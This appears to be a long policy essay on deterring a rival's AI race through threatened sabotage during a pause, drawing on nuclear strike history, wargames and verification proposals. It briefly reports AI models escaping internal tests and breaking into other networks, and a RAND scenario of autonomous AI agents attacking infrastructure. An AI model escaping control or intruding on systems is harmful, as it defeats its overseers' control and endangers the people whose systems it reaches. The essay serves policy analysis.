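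Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 war. PBS reports that it later let inspectors into almost all of its undamaged facilities, but it has kept them out of the bombed ones. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran has also continued building at a site near Natanz that it designed to survive bunker-busters.

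Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes the June strikes as a major blow both to Iran's nuclear programme and to the system for monitoring it. If a state leading in AI paused and then attacked a rival's AI programme, it could expect the same two effects. The attack might gain it several months, but it would then find it harder to tell when the rival had recovered and would have less reason to trust the next warning about the rival's progress.

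Iran is also an awkward precedent for deterrence. American and Israeli leaders threatened its programme for years, and Iran responded by collecting most of what it needed for a bomb without building one. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, calls this a policy of maintaining "nuclear threshold status". The rival in the twelve-month example similarly advances to the threshold and waits there. The threats may have helped to keep Iran from building a bomb, but it still got close to having one, and it was attacked even though it had stopped short. Another government could easily conclude from this that waiting just below a threshold is dangerous.

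### How typical these cases are

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied many more cases. They collected every attack on another state's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000, along with every known occasion when a state seriously considered one, and tested statistically what made an attack more likely. A history of violent conflict between the two states had a strong effect, and Fox and colleagues got the same estimate when they reran the analysis in 2020. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that states would accept major consequences to stop a programme they saw as a serious threat. Contrary to earlier arguments, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

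Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, report that some attacks hindered the target's nuclear programme, but that their success depended on conditions they did not expect to find in Iran. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work in one place, and Israel knew where it was. During the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, the United States missed Iraqi nuclear plants because it did not know they existed. The target's dependence on foreign suppliers also matters. France refused to help Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid, whereas Iran could rebuild largely on its own.

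When Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote, they counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Osirak and al-Kibar, which is far too few to give a reliable average for how long a strike delays a programme. The record probably also overstates how well strikes work, because governments are more likely to attack when they expect to succeed, so difficult targets tend to be missing from the sample.

| Attack | State of the programme | Estimated delay | Six months or more? |
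|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | One reactor, not yet operating | From almost nothing to 15 years | Disputed |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | One reactor, not yet operating | No known attempt to rebuild | Yes |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Thousands of working centrifuges | From almost nothing to about two years | Disputed |
| Iran, June 2025 | Uranium close to weapons grade | About three to nine months added to the time to a bomb | Perhaps |
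| Iran, from February 2026 | Badly damaged, with its uranium probably intact | No further delay by May | No |

The most lasting delay came from an attack on a programme at an early stage. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, argues that a state that has only begun nuclear research may decide rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find a seller for new equipment. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have more invested in the project. An attack may even persuade a hesitant government that it needs a bomb. The brief suggests that attacks on states between these extremes have mixed results.

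On this scale, a rival at the edge of an intelligence recursion is about as advanced as it could be. The leader would have to attack years earlier to reach the stage where nuclear strikes worked best, when the rival had done nothing most governments consider dangerous. The leader would then have few chips to destroy, but also very little evidence to justify the attack. China's AI industry passed that stage long ago.

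### How AI differs from uranium

The equivalent of Iran's surviving uranium would be the weights of the rival's best model. Weights are a harder target because the rival can keep spare copies of them. Iran has to store its uranium somewhere, and American satellites can watch the tunnel entrances.

Chips are a better target than enriched uranium, which a state can bury and still use decades later. Chips that survive an attack fall behind newer ones within a few years. They are also useless in storage, so the rival has to run them in datacenters that the leader has some chance of finding.

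However, better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that an AI project needs, whereas physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs. A rival that loses half of its chips might only need to wait until the other half is enough, even if nobody will sell it replacements. An attack would also scare off fewer suppliers than Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor did in 1981, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China.

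MIRI also doubts that something like Stuxnet would work as well against AI. The chips in a rival's datacenters may come from different makers and belong to different companies, so an attack that damages one cluster may not spread to the next. Operators who notice the damage can switch off the power.

There is no history of states sabotaging each other's AI projects, but tabletop exercises have simulated it. David Abecassis of MIRI writes that in two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides have often sabotaged each other covertly, and both have continued development at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He concedes that the sample is limited, and the evidence would be weak even with more games, because a game's designers decide how well sabotage works in it.

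A delay caused by sabotage could matter more in an AI race than in a nuclear programme. Nuclear programmes often last for decades, so a delay of six months rarely changes much. In an AI race where the two sides are months apart, the same delay could cover half of a one-year pause. Braut-Hegghammer asks, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" In this case, the leader would spend the time on safety work. That work would have to succeed before the rival recovered, because the attack would probably have left the rival more determined and less willing to share what it knew about safety.

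### Rivals that could hit back

A case from the 1960s more closely resembles a contest between great powers. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent one. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and attacking China's nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

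Fuhrmann argues that the United States held back because officials thought the military risks were too high. China was a huge country that had fought American troops in Korea only a decade earlier, and an attack could have started another war. The United States would also have had to act without much support. Soviet leaders showed no interest when the Kennedy administration sounded them out about joint action in 1963.

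American officials also doubted that an attack would achieve enough. They did not know where all of China's facilities were, and China could rebuild what it lost. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk of an attack. That September, President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. The test showed that their information was poor, since American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and China exploded a uranium one.

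Supporters of MAIM could fairly reply that the United States held back because it could tolerate a Chinese bomb, but that no state could tolerate a rival's superintelligence. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics partly support them, since states accept worse consequences when they feel more threatened. But most of the states in those statistics could not do their attackers great harm. China in 1964 was too dangerous to attack even without nuclear weapons.

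*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), considers three ways a race to AGI might lead to preventive war. It concludes that such a war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. That fits the nuclear record fairly well, because Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons when they bombed countries that did not. A leader in AI that attacked its rival would also be protecting an advantage, but the rival would have nuclear weapons.

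States have considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed countries. Some influential Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's facilities during their 1969 border crisis, but neither country attacked. The only such attack in Fuhrmann's survey was in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed by a wide margin. The leader would therefore be threatening a kind of attack that has never succeeded.

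India and Pakistan came closest to a standoff in which each side could sabotage the other. Indira Gandhi approved a plan to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites during the crisis of 1984. India held back partly because it feared international condemnation. Both countries continued their programmes despite the danger. In 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and in 1998 both tested nuclear weapons.

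## Whether the threat would be believed, and how its use could escalate

Even if the leader detects a crossing and can disable the rival's project, the leader's government still has to decide to attack a nuclear power over something that has not yet hurt anyone. The earlier calculation put the chance of that decision at 0.6. The rival will make its own estimate and has several reasons to make it lower.

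### Resolve

Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on datacenters as unacceptable. A government would need to be very confident that superintelligence would be decisive, and that its rival was close to building it, before launching such a strike.

Many analysts doubt that advanced AI would be decisive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain dominance by building AGI. The first to build it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that neither side reaches a moment when it is about to lose everything.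 If officials in the leading state think this way, they will not see any single step by the rival as worth a war.

The quality of the alarm also matters a great deal. Suppose the leader attacks only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, s the chance that the attack works, L the leader's loss if the rival succeeds, e the chance that the attack starts a major war, and K the leader's loss from that war. The leader then attacks only if:

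e < p × s × L / K

With s at 0.6, as before, the highest risk of war that the leader should accept is:

| How bad the rival's success would be | If the alarm is certainly real | If the alarm has a 27% chance of being real |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad as the war | 6% | 1.6% |
| Half as bad | 30% | 8% |
| Equally bad | 60% | 16% |

The last column uses the share of real alarms from the earlier example. A government that considers a major war ten times worse than losing the race should not act on such an alarm if doing so carries even a 2 percent chance of starting a major war. The risk from a covert cyberattack might be lower than that, but the risk from a missile strike on Chinese territory almost certainly would not be.

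A pausing leader could also restart its own project, which is safer than sabotage. This makes its threat less believable, because the rival will wonder why the leader would risk a war when it could go back to racing. The exception is a leader that paused because it thinks the next system could kill everyone. For that leader, restarting would add to the danger, and L might be as large as K. The pause is some evidence that the leader holds this view, since a government that gives up months of its lead presumably believes its own warnings. A threat of sabotage may therefore be slightly more believable from a state that has paused than from one that is still racing.

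The leader could also bluff. If the rival believed the bluff, the leader would get deterrence without the risk of attacking on a false alarm. But if the rival crossed the threshold and the leader didn't attack, the rival would probably take the leader's other threats less seriously, including any that protect the leader's allies.

### No declared policy

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced that it would sabotage a foreign AI project for crossing a threshold. A government may have a secret plan to do this, but it cannot deter a rival that does not know about the plan.

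CNAS, a Washington think tank, advised the United States in August to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China built it first. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, also said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese datacenters. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, goes too far when it describes the CNAS report as suggesting strikes. If the United States still needs an exercise to find out when it would intervene, it probably does not have a policy it could announce.

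Mazarr sees little sign that either the American or Chinese government is thinking in terms of sabotage. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. According to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single decisive threshold became apparent.

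If the leader wanted to make a threat, it could do so publicly or privately. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, so a private warning may be possible. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American government that negotiated under a Chinese threat could look weak at home, as if it had given in to blackmail. Chinese leaders would face some of the same pressure, so a private warning would be easier for them to heed. A public threat is more believable, because the leader would embarrass itself by backing down, but it is harder for the rival to obey.

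### Pressure to strike early

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in RAND's critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged. They also argue that mutual threats would be unstable. Each side would find it hard to tell when the other's AI was about to become dangerous, so it would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

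An exchange of sabotage would also hurt one side more than the other. A state that expects to lose the race has less to lose if its project is damaged, and may even welcome an exchange that sets both sides back. This is a serious problem for MAIM when one state is well ahead. But a leader that pauses loses its lead. In the twelve-month example, the rival catches up at month 6 and then moves ahead if it keeps going, so the pausing state now has a reason to welcome an exchange. The pausing state's threat should therefore be more believable late in the pause than at the start. By then, though, the rival has the more valuable project and more reason to strike first to protect it.

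Mazarr gives another reason for haste. A rival that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to block the attack. The leader would not know how long it had, so if it waited for better information, it might no longer be able to attack successfully.

Suppose an alarm about a rival has a 27 percent chance of being real, and an attack has a 60 percent chance of working and a 5 percent chance of starting a war. The leader counts a war as a loss of 100 and the rival's success as a loss of 50. Attacking at once is then worth 0.27 × 0.6 × 50 − 0.05 × 100, or about 3.1. Waiting to find out whether the alarm is real, and attacking only if it is, is worth 0.27 × (0.6 × 50 − 0.05 × 100), or 6.75, multiplied by the chance that an attack is still possible by then. Waiting is better if that chance is above about 46 percent. If it is lower, the leader does better to attack at once, even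 though the alarm is probably false.

A short deadline and poor information are enough to cause this, even if nobody is paranoid or reckless. The rival can do the same calculation, and may decide to hurry through the dangerous period or to attack before the leader does. In Root's model, too, the rivalry gets worse once preemptive strikes are possible.

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines for a first strike, but their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile because the other side could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state enforces the threshold by attacking first.

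### The rival can make threats too

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threat is that the target may be able to deter the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to consider this before launching a cyberattack on an American AI project, and a missile strike on the project would probably be even more dangerous. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

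Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting its AI projects and making their progress hard to judge from outside. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM if the two sides have not coordinated on thresholds and an escalation ladder.

In their example, China makes the threat and the United States is the target. If the United States is the leader that pauses, the roles are reversed. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so it may be less likely than the United States to answer a cyberattack with a nuclear strike. But the United States could hardly count on that restraint while firing missiles at Chinese territory. China could also retaliate against American datacenters, which the United States would need to restart its project.

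A nuclear response to one ruined training run is hard to imagine, and the 2018 policy was about much more damaging attacks. The leader's threat is therefore most believable when it involves the least escalatory measures. But most of the measures that might give the leader the six months it needs are ones the rival would least expect it to take.

### What Hendrycks and Khoja reply

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe a bid for total dominance, and that blocking such a bid is self-defense. They blame the race itself, not MAIM, for the risk of early or mistaken attacks, as they do for poor visibility. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

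*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage both tempts the United States to race and implies a greater risk of war between great powers.

This is a good answer to anyone who compares MAIM with an unrestrained race. But a leading state that has decided to pause is comparing a pause with threats to a pause without them. In both cases, it has stopped its own bid, so other states have less reason to attack it. The remaining danger is that the leading state will panic when the rival pulls ahead. If it would attack at that point anyway, the rival is better off knowing in advance what would provoke an attack, and here Hendrycks and Khoja have a point.

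They also argue that the escalation ladder makes the standoff safer. A rival that ignored the mild early steps, refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its project would confirm its hostile intentions. Other states could then justify a stronger response.

The ladder lets the leader start with something less drastic than a missile strike, but the leader could still run out of time. Suppose the rival needs three months to get from the threshold to a system that can block attacks. If the leader spends a month on each of the first three rungs, waiting to see how the rival reacts, it will run out of time before it reaches physical strikes. Skipping rungs would save time but give up much of the protection the ladder was supposed to provide. Fortification is also weak evidence of hostility, because after the Iranian strikes in the Gulf, even a government that only wants to keep its banks and hospitals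 online has good reason to protect its datacenters.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, meaning the ability to work out who carried out an attack. They add that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though its assumptions have often come under strain.

They are right that a state can stop a project without meeting the conditions for nuclear deterrence. But this argument does not address Wildeford and Delaney's main worry, that fear of the target's retaliation will stop the leader from attacking at all. Attribution also matters, because a rival that has lost its project may retaliate against whoever it thinks is responsible.

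### Working out who did it

Covert sabotage is safest for the leader if the rival mistakes it for a technical fault, but then it gives the rival no warning. Engineers who blame a fault will try the training run again, and their government will learn nothing about the leader's threshold.

The opposite mistake, taking an accident for sabotage, is more dangerous. A government that expects sabotage may see it in an ordinary failure, such as a broken cooling system or a disappointing model. The leader is the obvious suspect if it has announced a threat. A third country could also sabotage the rival's project and let the leader take the blame. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make such deception easier, because an advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and patterns of communication. They also mention that an AI system could itself become the attacker, with no clear operator.

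Models have already escaped from internal tests, and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) notes that software from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks. If an American model got into a Chinese AI laboratory this way during a standoff, Chinese investigators would find American software inside a datacenter that the United States had threatened to disable. The American government could truthfully say that it was an accident, but it might struggle to convince them. This risk is especially high for a leading state that paused because it could not show that its newest model would stay under control.

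RAND ran an exercise to see how American officials and analysts might handle an attack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, called Robot Insurgency. Across the runs, 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government principals or staff, played the president's most senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and critical infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

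In every run, the players debated who was responsible, because their answer determined what they wanted to do:

- If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

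They could not mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. They did find some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating datacenters that might be compromised. But they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

The scenario did not include a standing threat of sabotage between the two countries. If it had, the players would probably have suspected China more and expected less help from it. A Chinese government that discovered rogue agents in its own datacenters would face the same choice. If the leader had threatened those datacenters, China might well prepare for war when it needed to cooperate.

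Governments can also be misled by their own analysts. Biddle describes a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Nobody knows whether an interception would have led to war, and the incident did not involve China's progress in AI. But a ship's cargo is much easier to check than a claim that a foreign laboratory has begun an intelligence recursion.

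Excessive doubt could also be a problem. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports a warning from Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads the same command, that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. A leader who distrusts such information may ignore a real crossing, and a rival who distrusts it may not believe genuine evidence that the leader has paused AI development.

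### When a preventive attack becomes likely

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage threatening AI projects almost as a matter of course, while Burdette and Demelash think preventive war over AI is unlikely. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables on which they think the risk depends:

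- the kind of shift in the balance of power that a state expects
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

A pause makes the first variable worse for the leader, because the balance shifts towards the rival while the leader is paused. The last depends largely on relations between the two countries, which threats of sabotage are unlikely to improve. The other two restrain the leader as long as the rival has nuclear weapons and somewhere else to continue its work.

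Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Clark sees a dilemma in this, because policymakers ought to understand how powerful AI may become, but those who do are more likely to consider an attack. A state that threatens sabotage would face the same problem. To be believed, it has to convince its rival that it regards superintelligence as decisive, but succeeding would give the rival another reason to want superintelligence first.

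Uncertainty could either strengthen the case for preventive action or discourage it, according to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a RAND paper on how states might respond to losing the race to artificial general intelligence.

Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less attractive by building dispersed, hardened and redundant datacenters. This conflicts with the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep AI projects exposed. Hardening would discourage a nervous state from starting a war, but it would also protect a state that really was seeking dominance. A leading state that paused would want to protect its own datacenters while its rival's stayed open to attack, but the rival is unlikely to accept that.

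Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If the leader already has AGI when it pauses, its threat to stop the rival from catching up is therefore more believable than a threat to prevent a monopoly would be. The rival will probably also conclude that the leader is protecting a monopoly, whatever the leader says about safety.

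Exercises provide some further evidence. In Two Moonshots, another scenario in RAND's series, players who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. In the *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Rising* exercises that David Abecassis described, covert sabotage was common but only slowed the two sides down.

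These results are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's framework, but they are weak evidence about how often real governments would attack. Players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than they would be in office. In three of the four Robot Insurgency runs, most of the players were analysts rather than officials, and in all four runs the players took only the American side. RAND also designed the series to find out what a government would need to know and prepare in a crisis, not to estimate the chance of war.

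### The risk that threats add to a pause

With the starting figures used earlier, the leader's agencies raise an alarm in 13 percent of years. Suppose the leader attacks after 60 percent of alarms, and each attack has a 10 percent chance of starting a major war. Such a war would then start in about 0.8 percent of years, which gives a nearly 4 percent chance of war over a five-year pause. Almost three quarters of those wars would begin with an attack on a rival that had kept to the limit. In return, the attacks would stop a real crossing of the limit in about 1.3 percent of years.

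That is a poor trade if the threat only lets the leader stop crossings by force. Most of its value has to come from deterring the rival from trying to cross. If the rival would otherwise cross in 30 percent of years and the threat cuts this to 5 percent, a leader might reasonably accept the risk of war. But a rival that doubts the leader's information, resolve or ability to do lasting damage may not be deterred at all, and the leader would then have taken on the risk of war for little benefit.

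A leader that pauses without making threats avoids this risk. It can still spy on the rival, and it can answer a serious alarm by restarting its project, which is much less likely than an attack to start a war. Without threats, the rival is more likely to overtake the leader, which may still be tempted to attack if that happens. But the leader has not promised to attack, so it can take longer to check an alarm and can do nothing without backing down in public.

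## Comparing sabotage threats with other ways to protect a pause

A leader that pauses has to worry that its rival will race ahead or attack the leader's own project. A threat of sabotage mainly addresses the risk of the rival racing ahead, and it can make the risk of an attack worse. Most of the alternatives make an attack on the leader less likely or less harmful but leave the rival free to keep developing AI.

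### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways a state can try to prevent attacks on its AI projects. It can protect the projects so well that an attacker expects to fail. It can threaten to retaliate. It can also reassure the potential attacker or reward it for holding back.

A state has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can target whatever is left unprotected. Threatening retaliation looks cheaper to the United States, which already maintains a large military, but the attacker has to believe that the United States would retaliate. Reassurance may matter most to a government that sees no good outcome from waiting. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which started a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the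 race to AGI decisively.

These approaches conflict. Mueller warns that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". If the leader hardens its datacenters and spreads its work across more of them, the rival can no longer stop a sudden restart. Leaving them exposed may reassure the rival, but the rival may also take the chance to cripple the project. Exposure would also be hard for the US government to arrange, because the American AI industry is huge, has plenty of duplicate capacity and is mostly privately owned. And exposure reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter.

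A pause makes it a little easier for the leader to choose which sites to protect from sabotage. While its largest training cluster has no frontier work to do, the leader could leave that cluster exposed and protect the sites that hospitals, banks and other customers depend on. The rival would still worry about copies of the failed model stored elsewhere.

Mueller favours measures that protect AI projects without helping a state attack anyone, such as spare capacity. This is sensible advice for averting attacks, but it weakens the position of a leading state that relies on threats of sabotage, because a rival with enough spare capacity can ignore them. The leading state would have to object to precautions that it is probably taking itself.

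### Making it less dangerous to fall behind

Mazarr would drop the threat. In his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States also gathers as much intelligence as it can about AI abroad and keeps investing in its own. Above all, it prepares its society for AI-related disasters, with better cybersecurity and plans for working with damaged systems. Mazarr expects the path to superintelligence to bring a long series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist making a pathogen or a model escaping human control, and destroying a rival's datacenters would do little about most of them.

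For a leader that pauses, the mutual promise would protect the stopped project but would not hold the rival back. A close precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, which did not stop either country from testing nuclear weapons ten years later. The strategy is also poorly suited to a long pause, because Mazarr insists that the United States must not let anyone else gain a significant lead. A leader six months ahead could pause for six months and come out level, but it could hardly pause for five years without giving a rival such a lead.

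Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other too little. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties. A penalty for breaking the promise, such as a ruined reputation, may seem heavy now but trivial once AI has made the country far more powerful. Intentions can also change, and any five-year pause would include at least one American presidential election.

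Patell and Guest conclude that a rival is hard to reassure if it is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power. A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that such power is possible, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states, because a small increase in confidence may then be enough to prevent a war. A pause could provide some of that confidence, since the leader gives up progress every month the pause lasts. But Patell and Guest also warn that an aggressive state might be willing to wait, so a suspicious rival could think the leader is only biding its time.

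Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that relies less on the rival's goodwill. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and they say Rideout is not meant to win the race or slow it. It could still help a leader that pauses, because the leader can start these preparations alone and would lose less if the rival overtook it.

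This kind of preparation would also weaken a sabotage threat. In the earlier example, the leader considered the rival's success half as bad as a major war, and the alarm had a 27 percent chance of being real. That leader would accept up to an 8 percent risk of war to stop the rival. If preparation halved the loss from the rival's success, the limit would fall to 4 percent, and the rival would have more reason to ignore the threat.

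How much preparation helps depends on what goes wrong. Scher and colleagues expect that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, will remain cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may take time to catch up. Countermeasures against Chinese weapons would be less useful still if China lost control of a superintelligence, so a leader that paused because it feared such an accident would gain the least from Rideout.

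A state can prepare for the worst without ruling out a deal. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a broader RAND strategy called Freedom of Action, under which the United States would prepare society for disruption and build technology to verify possible agreements. RAND argues that nobody yet knows which policy is best, so the country should spend money now to keep its options open.

### Stopping both sides at once

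Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China halt dangerous AI development together and enforce the halt on everyone else. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The limits in the draft apply early and are fairly easy to check. States would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

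The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would soon make the other limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year, and after three years a single chip would exceed the limit. Research is harder to monitor than chips, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

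A mutual deal most directly addresses the leader's first worry, because the rival stops when the leader does. In the twelve-month example, the leader would resume work with its whole six-month lead. But China might refuse because it would stay in second place. Salib argues that the United States must therefore be prepared to use a threat to encourage a deal. The leader could, for example, threaten to restrict trade, which would not depend on finding or destroying chips. It could lift the restrictions if an alarm turned out to be false, but they would also hurt its own economy.

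The halt would also require far more than a leader with one failed model may want to give. It could last for decades, and the leader would have to stop training runs much smaller than its largest ones. Scher and colleagues want states to act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards the rules would have to control how people run that system as well as how they train new ones. A leader that paused after a failed safety test may already have such a system, so its agreement would need more intrusive checks than those Scher and colleagues drafted.

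They acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for a halt did not exist and suggested starting with transparency measures. Governments have since become more interested. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' upcoming meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has explained how this would work, and it would not slow AI development.

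Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a way to reinforce an agreement without new enforcement mechanisms. People would publicly agree that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking the rules should suffer a punishment greater than the gain. The future superintelligence itself would impose the punishment. If it has roughly human ideas about treachery and learns of the agreement, perhaps from its training data, it might refuse to reward the people who cheated to build it. Manheim argues that builders would be foolish to trust a superintelligence that lacks those ideas.

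A government might disagree and expect its own system to be loyal to it alone. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its own superintelligence would deny it the prize. With the starting figures used earlier, W falls from 100 to 80, and the leader needs a 0.67 chance of stopping the rival instead of 0.73. That is a small improvement, but it requires very little, and Manheim expects the agreement to shift incentives at least marginally. The idea also depends on the rival having signed an agreement that it could then betray.

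### What inspectors could check

The leader needs to know whether the rival is complying, and the rival needs to know whether the leader has stopped. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many other claims states might want to check, including how much computing power a developer has and whether it ran particular safety tests.

Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could start immediately if states gave inspectors access to their datacenters. Checking a chip's location remotely would require a mechanism on the chip itself, and Scher and colleagues considered this technology at an early stage in late 2025. They also pointed out that if nobody knew where the chips were, the owner could choose not to update the chips' software.

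Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the owner's secrets. Arms control has dealt with a similar problem. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent measurement that would reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. A pause is easier to check, because inspectors mainly need to know whether a large training run is under way.

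*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches one method. Network taps capture data passing through the datacenter's network. The owner commits in advance to records of what the chips did, so it cannot change them later. Inspectors then check a random sample of the records on machines with no outside connection, which keeps the owner's secrets in the building. They can also repeat the computation on several different machines, in case someone has tampered with one.

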